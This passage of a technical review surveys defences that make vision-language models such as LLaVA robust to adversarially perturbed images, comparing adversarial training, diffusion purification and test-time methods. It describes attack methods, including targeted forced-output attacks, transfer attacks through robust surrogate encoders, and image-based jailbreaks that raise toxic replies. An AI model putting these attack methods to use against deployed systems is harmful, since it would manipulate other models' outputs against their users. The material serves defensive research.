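In a smaller jailbreak test, the group gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts. With an unaltered image, it complied with 12 when CLIP was its vision encoder and 13 when FARE was. With an image optimised at 16/255, it complied with 24 using CLIP but only 15 using FARE. FARE therefore prevented most of the additional compliance caused by the attack, but did not reduce the compliance already seen with an unaltered image. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 prompts using CLIP and 23 using FARE. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

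They also checked whether the new encoder harmed multi-step reasoning, using the ScienceQA questions that come with images. Accuracy was 64.5% with CLIP and 62.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. They did not attack these images, so the result shows only how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images.

Mei and colleagues later attacked the robust encoders at 8/255, again without using the language model. LLaVA with FARE had a captioning score of 48.6 on images optimised against FARE, but only 25.1 on images optimised against TeCoA. Athalye and colleagues list a transfer attack beating a direct one as one of their warning signs, so the 48.6 probably overestimates FARE's robustness.

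Their results also show that publishing a robust encoder can give attackers a better surrogate for attacking undefended models. Images optimised against FARE at 16/255 reduced the captioning score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9. Images optimised against ordinary CLIP reduced it only to 55.2. Mei and colleagues suggest that fooling a robust encoder requires larger changes to the image's apparent meaning, which other encoders also respond to.

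### Sim-CLIP changes the distance

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that distances between high-dimensional vectors become nearly uniform, which makes related and unrelated images hard to separate, and that squared distance favours similarity between pixels over similarity of meaning. The second objection seems misplaced, because FARE measures distance between embeddings and not between pixels. The first is also weaker than it looks. For vectors u and v scaled to length one,

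‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v)

so the cosine loss is itself a squared distance, calculated after discarding the vectors' lengths. Those are the lengths that Schlarmann and colleagues wanted to preserve for VLMs.

Sim-CLIP also has no fixed target, because it compares clean and attacked vectors from the same encoder as it trains. The encoder could then achieve perfect similarity by giving every image the same vector. To prevent this, Sim-CLIP treats the clean vector as a constant while it adjusts the attacked one, then swaps the roles and averages the two losses.

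In Hossain and Imteaj's tests on LLaVA with attacks at 4/255, Sim-CLIP scored 90.3 on captioning and FARE scored 83.5, both after training at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 40.9 for FARE with the same VLM, dataset and budgets. Undefended CLIP also scored higher in Hossain and Imteaj's tests (13.5, compared with 3.1), which suggests that they used a weaker attack. The absolute scores in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and Sim-CLIP's 7-point advantage may not hold under a stronger attack.

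### AdPO trains through a small language model

In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder with an adapted form of preference optimisation, which developers normally use to make a language model favour one answer over another. For training, they joined CLIP to a language model with only 450 million parameters and updated only the encoder's weights.

For each photograph x, the method first makes an attacked version x + δ by pushing its embedding away from the original, as FARE does. The small VLM describes both pictures. Its description of the clean photograph, y⁺, becomes the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked one, y⁻, becomes the rejected answer. No person has to label anything. The main loss is

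−log σ( β·[ r(y⁺, x) − r(y⁻, x + δ) ] ), with r(y, x) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the good description of the clean photograph, or less likely to give the bad description of the attacked one.

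This loss does not specify what the model should write about the attacked photograph. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second loss that raises the probability of y⁺ when the input is x + δ. To reduce overfitting, it gives more weight to words that are already likely under the model. They then put the trained encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was not used in training. The table gives their comparison for encoders trained at 2/255.

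| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 31.8 | 72.4 | 23.8 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 |

AdPO lost almost no performance on clean images and scored about 15 points higher than FARE under attack on both tasks, while Sim-CLIP's advantage over FARE shrank to less than a point. But the FARE scores are identical to Schlarmann and colleagues' published scores, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. If Liu and colleagues' own attack was even slightly weaker than the one behind those scores, the comparison would overstate AdPO's advantage. In a 2026 re-test, Malik and colleagues still found that AdPO outperformed FARE, but that it was similarly limited under strong attacks.

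### Captions instead of class labels

During training, FARE's attack pushes an image's vector as far as it can from its original position, in a direction that may not matter to someone asking about the picture. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, tried to correct this with text. They had a VLM write a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet photograph, then added a second term to FARE's loss. This term is high when the attacked image matches other photographs' captions better than its own. The attack therefore pushes the image away from everything its caption mentions, and the encoder learns to keep them together.

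Fine-tuning with captions outperformed FARE on a CLIP encoder smaller than LLaVA's. Average robust accuracy over 16 classification datasets rose from 22.4% to 25.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.6%. Descriptive words contributed to the gain, since robust accuracy was only 24.3% when the captions had no adjectives or adverbs.

On the encoder size that LLaVA uses, the caption method had higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% versus 54.5%) but lower average robust accuracy (24.7% versus 25.5%). The lower robust average is due to one of the 12 datasets, a two-class medical test. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same answer. Without that dataset, the caption method's average robust accuracy is about 0.8 points higher than FARE's. Waseda and colleagues tested only classification, so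 the gain for a complete VLM is unknown.

### Staying close to CLIP

All these encoders must work with components trained on CLIP's original vectors. FARE includes this requirement directly in its loss. AdPO imposes it through a language model already trained on CLIP's vectors, and Sim-CLIP relies on starting from CLIP and training only briefly. Other methods refine the requirement. *LORE* (2025) explicitly constrains the encoder to stay close to the original, with a setting that controls the balance between clean performance and robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the constraint to each image, using the responses of CLIP's text encoder.

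Malik and colleagues argue that the requirement fundamentally limits robustness. A simple case shows how it could. Suppose two photographs differ by at most 8/255 in every pixel value, perhaps in some faint lettering, and CLIP's vectors for them are a distance of 10 apart. The picture halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. A robust encoder must give that picture a vector close to both of CLIP's, but any vector is at least 5 away from one of them, so FARE's loss on that photograph cannot fall below 25. Copying CLIP therefore conflicts with resisting the attacker wherever CLIP is sensitive to details that an attacker could erase.

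In FARE's measurements, raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced the average squared distance under attack from 103.9 to 81.9, but increased the distance on unaltered images from 32.7 to 47.6.

It is less clear that this conflict explains FARE's scores. AdPO's encoder also works in an unmodified LLaVA, so if its reported gains are even partly real, FARE had not reached the limit of robustness possible without changing the rest of the model. FARE's two passes through ImageNet may have been too little training. Telling these explanations apart requires encoders with much more adversarial training, and a language model trained on their vectors instead of CLIP's.

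## Adversarial training from the start and through the whole model

Two studies have trained VLMs around encoders of this kind, without requiring their vectors to stay close to CLIP's. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP-style encoder on attacked images from the beginning, then trained a VLM on attacked images too. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues compared several such encoders and tested when adversarial training of the other components helps. Both groups measured far higher robust accuracy than FARE's, but their best models still lose between a quarter and a half of their question-answering accuracy under a white-box attack at 8/255.

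### Pre-training on attacked images

In ordinary CLIP training, the model sees a batch of images and captions and learns which belong together. Wang, Xie and colleagues attack every image first. For image i, the main part of the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ], with sᵢₖ = cos(φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), ψ(tₖ))

where tₖ is the caption of image k, φ and ψ are the image and text encoders, and τ is a learned constant. A second part does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. The attack chooses δᵢ to raise the loss, and training adjusts φ to lower it. TeCoA's loss has nearly the same form, but compares each image with ImageNet's class names instead of with captions.

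Suppose a batch contains two photographs and τ is 0.1. The first photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with the other, so the model gives the correct match a probability of 88%. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.15 and 0.25, the probability falls to 27%. The encoder must then learn to restore the match for the attacked photograph. This loss does not use the vectors of OpenAI's CLIP.

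The images came from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion image–caption pairs from the web. The group mixed the original captions with AI-written ones in equal parts, added a loss for generating captions, and kept the text encoder frozen after training it on clean data. They call the resulting encoder ΔCLIP. Its training had three stages:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
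|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112×112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224×224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336×336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Most of the training therefore used small images and a weak attack. An overlapping team had already tested this approach on an ImageNet classifier in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Starting with 112×112 images cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Starting with one attack step instead of three halved the remaining computation and left robust accuracy unchanged. Without the short final stage at full resolution, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

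Even with these savings, training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. If each attack step and each weight update counts as one image computation, adjusted for image size, ΔCLIP's training took about 7.3 billion computations on 224×224 images. That is roughly 260 times FARE's total of about 28 million, and ΔCLIP also used a larger network.

The extra training helped most on images unlike those in ImageNet. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP classified 91.7% correctly without an attack and 88.0% under attack at 4/255, while FARE scored 63.8% and 12.7%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 60.0% for ΔCLIP and 35.4% for FARE. Satellite photographs were an exception. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy there was only 37.8%, and its robust accuracy of 5.0% was below FARE's 11.1%, so even training on a billion web images did not prepare it for every kind of image.

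### Attacking LLaVA while it learns to follow instructions

Wang, Xie and colleagues then put ΔCLIP into LLaVA-1.5 and trained two kinds of model. They trained ΔLLaVA on clean images in LLaVA's usual way, so its only protection came from the encoder. For Δ²LLaVA, they also attacked the images during instruction tuning, when the model learns to answer questions and follow requests. They used PGD to alter each image to make the model predict the wrong next token, and trained the model to predict the right one despite the change. One version used three PGD steps at 4/255 and another used five steps at 8/255. The second took about a day and a half to train on 32 A5000 graphics processors.

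For the evaluation, the group used APGD-Ensemble, as Schlarmann and colleagues had.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) | VQAv2, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
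| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. On VQAv2 at 8/255, replacing FARE with ΔCLIP added about 20 points, and adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 added another 11. Under attack, the final model still lost 17 of its 69.5 points on VQAv2 and fell from 38.2% to 22.5% on TextVQA.

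ΔCLIP has two advantages in this comparison that are unrelated to adversarial training. It is a larger network than the other encoders in the table, and it processes 336×336 images while they process 224×224. Compared with a standard LLaVA that also takes 336×336 images, ΔLLaVA was slightly behind in clean accuracy on VQAv2 instead of ahead (75.9% against 76.6%). These advantages may explain some of the 46-point lead over FARE in captioning at 8/255, but neither could plausibly explain all of it.

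Adversarial instruction tuning made a bigger difference against attackers who wanted a particular output. The group tried to make the models output six chosen texts, using ten images for each text and 5,000 APGD steps. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of attempts against LLaVA with FARE and 55% against ΔLLaVA, but only 3.3% against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. A robust encoder alone was little help at that budget. However, the Δ²LLaVA model still described the images poorly, with a captioning score of 37.0, compared with 107.8 under the same attack at 4/255.

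Images optimised against Δ²LLaVA at 16/255 also looked different, with parts of the attacker's target text visible in them, although the attack adjusted pixel values without any instruction to draw letters. Having to write part of the message into the image makes the attacker's task harder, and a person may notice the text.

### Predicting which encoders will suit a VLM

Malik and colleagues started from encoders that other groups had already trained and published. Training a VLM around each one takes far longer than testing the encoder by itself, so they looked for a quick way to choose between them. They fitted a single linear map W from a robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, by minimising

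1 − cos(φ_c(x), W·φ_r(x))

averaged over images, where φ_c is CLIP's encoder and φ_r is the robust one. Neither encoder changes during this fitting. They then used CLIP's text vectors to classify images through the map and attacked the whole arrangement with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. If accuracy stays high, the robust encoder already organises images in a way that language can describe, even if its vectors look nothing like CLIP's.

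Two encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on Malik and colleagues' test. Wang, Li and colleagues trained them on attacked web images with captions and then on attacked ImageNet images. They report that the largest AdvXL model, which has a billion parameters, correctly classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Four networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse on Malik and colleagues' test, even though they are robust classifiers.

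The test's predictions held when Malik and colleagues trained VLMs, but they did this with only three of the encoders: AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and ViT-B/16, one of the ImageNet-only networks. ViT-B/16 is also much smaller than the other two, which could explain part of its poor result. The test can probably rule out encoders that capture little about language, but whether it can rank two good ones is unknown.

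The best results came from AdvXLCLIP, a version of AdvXL whose training stops before the ImageNet stage, rather than from the encoder with the best classification record. In LLaVA, the L-sized AdvXLCLIP reached 39.0% on TextVQA without an attack, while the larger AdvXL-G reached only 22.6%. ImageNet training seems to discard detail that a VLM needs for reading but a classifier doesn't need. The L-sized AdvXLCLIP also has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, so comparing the two avoids the difference in network size that complicates ΔCLIP's results.

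### How the choice of attack changed the ranking

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains the projection between the encoder and the language model on image–text pairs, and the second, instruction tuning, trains the projection and the language model together. Malik and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336×336 for a fairer comparison.

They tested each model on 500 images per dataset, using both single APGD and APGD-Ensemble. Single APGD is designed to make only one reference answer unlikely, so a model under attack can still give another correct answer.

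The table shows averages over four question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. For the last row, Malik and colleagues also attacked the images during instruction tuning.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, APGD (%) | Questions, ensemble (%) | Captions, clean | Captions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.55 | 12.48 | 0 | 100.3 | 1.1 |
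| FARE | 48.54 | 25.92 | 14.19 | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.37 | 21.77 | 13.12 | 85.6 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 36.60 | 19.08 | 10.12 | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-H | 44.58 | 25.76 | 21.28 | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL-G | 45.81 | 27.57 | 22.40 | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.86 | 32.53 | 25.92 | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 49.44 | 34.04 | 30.19 | 92.1 | 43.5 |

FARE and AdvXL-H appear almost equally robust on questions under single APGD, with FARE marginally ahead, but AdvXL-H leads by 7 points under APGD-Ensemble. FARE lost almost half of its apparent robust accuracy under the stronger attack, while AdvXL-H lost less than a fifth. A developer who had relied on single APGD would have seen no reason to choose AdvXL-H, the encoder with more adversarial training.

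Sim-CLIP came out slightly behind FARE on both tasks, which reverses the order in Hossain and Imteaj's own tests.

Transferred images would have overstated robustness even more than single APGD. In a separate test, LLaVA with AdvXL-G had a captioning score of 109.8 on images optimised against LLaVA with CLIP at 8/255, almost the same as its clean score of 110.4. Images optimised against AdvXL-G itself reduced the score to 46.6.

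### What limited FARE

FARE may have been weak under strong attacks because its encoder was not robust enough, or because the language model had learned from CLIP's vectors and handled FARE's badly. One of Malik and colleagues' additional tests helps to separate these explanations. In the main experiment, they tuned the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the additional test, they updated all of the language model's weights to give it the best chance of adapting to each encoder.

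With FARE, further adaptation of the language model raised the clean captioning score on COCO from 108.7 to 117.3, which recovered much of the performance lost by using that encoder. The score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 barely changed, from 17.9 to 18.0. AdvXL-G scored 47.1 under the same conditions, so the encoder was what limited robustness.

These results fit Malik and colleagues' argument that staying close to CLIP limits FARE, but they do not isolate that cause. The AdvXL encoders did not have to stay close to CLIP, but they were also trained on vastly more attacked images than FARE was. Training with FARE's loss on a billion web images could separate the two effects, but neither study did this.

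### When adversarial tuning helps and when it does harm

Malik and colleagues next attacked images during instruction tuning, with three PGD steps at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen, so only the projection and the language model could adapt.

With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this reduced clean performance without improving robustness. The average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, scores on both tasks were effectively zero. Even under single APGD at 4/255, question-answering accuracy fell from 14.0% to 8.4%. Wang, Xie and colleagues had a similar result and describe their model from ordinary CLIP as "completely crashed".

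A likely reason is that an attack at 4/255 can move CLIP's vectors so far that they no longer represent what the picture shows. If this happens to every training image, the language model gets no reliable information from the images and may learn to ignore them, so it would answer badly on clean images too. A frozen encoder cannot learn to correct the vectors, although Wang, Xie and colleagues' usual recipe lets the encoder change slowly.

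An ordinary CLIP encoder can still become robust through fine-tuning. FARE starts from one and gains a good deal of robustness, but it gives the encoder a stable target, whereas here the only training signal was whether the language model predicted the right words.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same procedure raised question-answering accuracy under APGD-Ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2% and the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5. The accuracy gain is about three standard errors if the two accuracies are independent, so it is probably real, but the captioning gain is small. Clean performance fell by 2.4 points on question answering and 4.0 on captioning.

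Malik and colleagues also varied the procedure:

- Updating the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning reduced the captioning score under APGD-Ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean performance improved slightly.
- Attacking images in the first stage as well as the second changed the ensemble scores little, to 42.0 on captions and 30.7% on questions.
- One PGD step gave 27.3% on questions and five steps gave 29.8%, so a longer training attack brought no benefit over three steps.

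The first result suggests that a short period of tuning can undo some of what the encoder learned from billions of attacked images. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated ΔCLIP while training Δ²LLaVA, at one-twentieth of the learning rate they used elsewhere, and robustness still improved. They did not try freezing ΔCLIP, which might have worked better.

Some VLMs combine several encoders to capture more detail, but adding a second encoder also did harm when that encoder was weak against attacks. Under APGD at 8/255, LLaVA's captioning score on COCO was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, 10.9 with AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP together, and 8.4 with CLIP alone. The attacker needs to corrupt only the weaker encoder's vectors, and the language model cannot distinguish the corrupted vectors from the reliable ones.

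### Forced outputs and jailbreaks

Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 10,000 steps. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L largely prevented the attacker from forcing a chosen caption, while FARE resisted only partly at 4/255 and mostly failed at 8/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues had reported a 1.7% attack success rate against FARE at 8/255, but their attack was half as long and used different target texts and image sizes. Schlarmann and colleagues had found that short targeted attacks can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability, so the low attack success rates for Δ²LLaVA may also rise under a longer attack.

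To test jailbreaks, Malik and colleagues optimised images against each model and combined them with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset designed to draw out offensive text. They counted the toxic replies with an automatic classifier. None of the models had been trained against jailbreaks.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic replies, 16/255 | Toxic replies, 64/255 | Toxic replies, 128/255 |
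|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the most robust model gave about a third as many toxic replies as undefended LLaVA. It did modestly better than FARE at that budget and far better at 128/255, where FARE did worse than CLIP. Adversarial instruction tuning added little to the robustness the encoder already provided.

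These counts are less certain than the accuracy results. Undefended LLaVA gave fewer toxic replies at 64/255 than at 16/255, which suggests that the attack missed some harmful images. The comparison also has no count for unaltered images. Many of these prompts can produce toxic text without an image, so some of the 196 replies may have nothing to do with the attack. The classifier detects offensive language and might not flag politely worded instructions for making a weapon.

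### What the robustness costs

The loss of clean accuracy is smaller than with FARE, but it grows with each added defence. On Malik and colleagues' four question-answering datasets, average accuracy was 54.6% with CLIP, 51.9% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 49.4% after adversarial tuning. The drop was larger on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, where accuracy fell from 42.9% to 39.0% and then to 36.3%. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested illustrated science questions, the closest to a reasoning task in either study. Accuracy on these fell from 69.6% to 67.0% for the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255, but they did not test the questions with attacked images.

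Robust encoders can also cope worse than standard ones with ordinary image damage such as fog and low contrast. Malik and colleagues measured how much the COCO captioning score dropped between the mildest and most severe form of each type of damage. The drop for fog was 14% with CLIP and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L, and the drop for low contrast was 31% and 95%. One plausible cause is that low contrast shrinks the real differences between pixels to about the size of the changes the encoder has learned to ignore. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than CLIP on compressed images and slightly better under some kinds of noise, but it would be a poor choice for a road camera that has to work in fog.

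Protection also depends on the budget used in training. The Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 did better than the one trained at 8/255 on clean images and against attacks at 4/255, but 8.5 points worse on VQAv2 at 8/255. The drop was steeper for FARE in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its classification accuracy was 70.6% on clean images, 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255, a budget its training had not covered. Developers therefore have to guess how large a change an attacker will make, and training for a larger change lowers accuracy on clean images.

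The most common objection is the amount of computation required. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training from scratch impractical for large VLMs because of the computation and data it needs, and fine-tunes only the encoder. ΔCLIP and AdvXL weaken this objection for the encoder. The pre-training has to be done only once, and others can then use the result, as Malik and colleagues did with published weights.

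Adversarial instruction tuning is harder to share, because each developer must run the attack through its own language model, which takes more compute as the model gets larger. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters and was trained with a single round of instruction tuning. Frontier models are far larger and go through many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Neither study tested whether a robust encoder stays robust through that much training, and the damage from updating the encoder during tuning is a reason to doubt that it would.

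Even after this training, the best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison lost 39% of its question-answering accuracy and more than half of its captioning score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. Its TextVQA accuracy fell by about half, from 36.3% to 18.4%. For developers who can't retrain, Malik and colleagues also tested random noise and defensive prompts, which don't change the model's weights.

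## Adding noise to the image or cleaning it before the model answers

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still alter the image before the encoder processes it, or correct the vectors the encoder outputs. Like longer reasoning, this uses extra compute at inference time, but to process pixels or features rather than generate words. Most tests of these defences use an unaware attacker, who has the model's weights and gradients but optimises images against the undefended model. A defence can score above 50% against such an attacker and 4% against an adaptive one, who optimises against the defended model.

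### Random noise

The simplest of these defences adds a fresh random number to every pixel value before the model sees the image. It needs no training and almost no computation. Malik and colleagues tested uniform and Gaussian noise on LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Without noise, this model scores close to zero under APGD-Ensemble. With noise, its scores on attacked images rose to about the level of LLaVA models with adversarially trained encoders, and its performance on clean images hardly changed. They call this a black-box setting, even though the attacker has the weights, because the attacker does not know what happens to the image at inference time.

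A further test used an attacker who knew about the noise. The attacker ran APGD-Ensemble with EOT, averaging at each step over several noisy copies that covered the defence's noise range. Most of the recovery remained under this attack too.

Malik and colleagues argue that noise can help because an attacked image is fragile. Clean images lie in a broad region that the encoder learned during training, where small changes to the image have little effect. The attack finds a point outside that region, and random noise tends to move the image away from that point. This explanation relies on the encoder being nonlinear. In the linear example from the first section, random noise barely moved the score, so it could not have undone the attack.

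Two measurements support this account. As the noise increased, the vectors of attacked images moved much further than those of clean images. They also moved closer to the vectors of their clean originals, as the cosine similarity measured just before the language model rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise undid only part of the damage, since full recovery would give a similarity of 1. In the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise barely changed it, which explains why noise added little to that model's robustness.

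The same account suggests that an attacker could defeat the defence with an image that stays harmful across the full range of noisy copies. EOT searches for such an image, but its success depends on the number of steps and noise draws, and each draw takes a lot of compute on a model of LLaVA's size.

Malik and colleagues write that the gains hold against the EOT attack but "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries". They recommend noise as a practical defence against attackers who don't know about it, but warn that someone who does could design a better attack. Adding more noise also hurts performance. The ordinary LLaVA lost 34% of its captioning score on COCO and 19% of its accuracy on VQAv2 between the mildest and most severe Gaussian noise in a standard set of image corruptions.

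### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learned to remove Gaussian noise in small steps. A defender can add enough noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, then use the diffusion model to remove both. The attack survives if the defender adds too little noise, but too much destroys details that the diffusion model then has to invent. An earlier method, DiffPure, used the same amount of noise for every image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffCAP, which chooses the amount for each image separately.

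The noisy image at time t is

x(t) = √α(t)·x + √(1 − α(t))·η

where x is the incoming image, η is Gaussian noise, and α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. DiffCAP then works as follows:

1. A small CLIP encoder computes a vector for the image.
2. The software raises t by 0.01, which adds a little noise, and computes the vector again.
3. If the cosine similarity between the last two vectors is at least 0.96, the noising stops. Otherwise it continues.
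4. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the VLM answers from the cleaned picture.

The stopping rule relies on the fragility of attacked images, which Malik and colleagues later measured. An attacked image's vector changes sharply when noise is added, so once the changes become small, the attack has probably lost its effect. To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the size of these changes no longer distinguished the two groups. They used the clean images' average similarity at that point as the threshold.

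Cleaning takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure. Almost all of the 1.1 seconds goes into removing the noise, since each round of adding noise and checking takes only about 10 milliseconds.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results against an unaware attacker, a setting that Fu and colleagues call grey-box.

| Cleaning method | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) | TextVQA, clean (%) | TextVQA, 4/255 (%) |
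|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained JPEG compression | 113.3 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 3.4 | 73.3 | 2.1 | 36.1 | 1.4 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

DiffCAP restored almost all of the model's abilities except reading text in images. It lowered the TextVQA score on clean images by nearly 9 points, probably because the diffusion model redraws small letters imperfectly. CLIPure failed because it cleans only CLIP's class token, which LLaVA does not use.

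Fu and colleagues also compare DiffCAP with FARE. At 4/255, DiffCAP's captioning score is 116.9 and FARE's best is 40.9. But only the attack on FARE took the defence into account, using images optimised against LLaVA with the FARE encoder inside it. The images used to test DiffCAP were optimised against LLaVA without DiffCAP. Malik and colleagues' transfer tests allow a fairer comparison, because they used images optimised against ordinary LLaVA. At 4/255, their LLaVA retrained around FARE scored 117.4, almost exactly its clean score, so FARE did as well as DiffCAP against an attacker unaware of the defence.

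Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against their own adaptive attack at 8/255. The attack combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smoother approximation when the attacker computes gradients. LLaVA with DiffCAP still scored 114.9 on COCO and 66.9% on VQAv2. Malik and colleagues' best adversarially tuned model scored 56.2 on COCO and 42.8% on VQAv2 at the same budget, under APGD-Ensemble. If the two attacks were equally strong, DiffCAP would be by far the better defence.

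The attacks were probably not equally strong. In the adaptive experiment, plain APGD at 8/255 left undefended LLaVA with 23.4% accuracy on VQAv2, whereas the attack in Fu and colleagues' main tests had reduced it to zero at half the budget. The adaptive attack therefore seems to build on a weaker attack than the one in the main tests. Adding EOT to BPDA raised the defended model's score in four of eight comparisons, although it should make the attack stronger.

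Fu and colleagues attribute part of DiffCAP's resistance to its unpredictable number of noising steps, which makes gradients hard to approximate. This is a reason to suspect gradient masking, as in the multi-scale ensemble. DiffCAP may be more robust than that ensemble was, but this experiment cannot show whether it is.

### Adapting CLIP to each image

Two methods from 2026 defend CLIP when it is used as an image classifier. Both start by making 63 copies of the image, altered by random crops, flips and similar changes. An attacker optimises each pixel change for its exact position, so cropping and resizing partly break the pattern, and some copies still resemble the right class. Averaging the predictions over the copies is alone a fair defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

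Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, correct the image's vectors directly:

1. CLIP encodes the original picture and its 63 copies once, giving vectors f₀ to f₆₃.
2. The software subtracts f₀ from each of the others and finds the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences. Attacked images need about two directions on average with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, and clean images about thirteen.
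3. It gives each vector a weight wᵢ, which is higher if the vector lies close to its five nearest neighbours.
4. It takes one gradient step to find a single shift Δ along those directions that lowers Σ wᵢ·H(p(fᵢ + Δ)), where p is the predicted distribution over classes and H is its entropy.
5. The weighted average of the shifted predictions gives the answer.

Entropy is low when a prediction is confident, so the shift pushes all the copies towards a confident answer. This helps if most of them already lean towards the right class, but it can also strengthen a mistake. The shift did little to restore the clean image's vector, raising similarity to it only from 0.347 to 0.374.

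Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 0.0% without a defence to 31.8% with plain averaging over copies and 45.8% with T-VSS. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 60.4%. With 64 views, T-VSS took 0.38 seconds per image on a smaller CLIP model. Using 16 views cut this to 0.09 seconds and lowered robust accuracy by just over one point on the dataset that Jang and colleagues timed.

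Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, treat the 64 views as a set and compare it with a set of four prompts for each class. They adjust the prompts with one gradient step per image and measure the distance between the sets by optimal transport, the cheapest way to match one set to the other:

d = min Σ Tₙₘ·(1 − cos(xₙ, zₘ))

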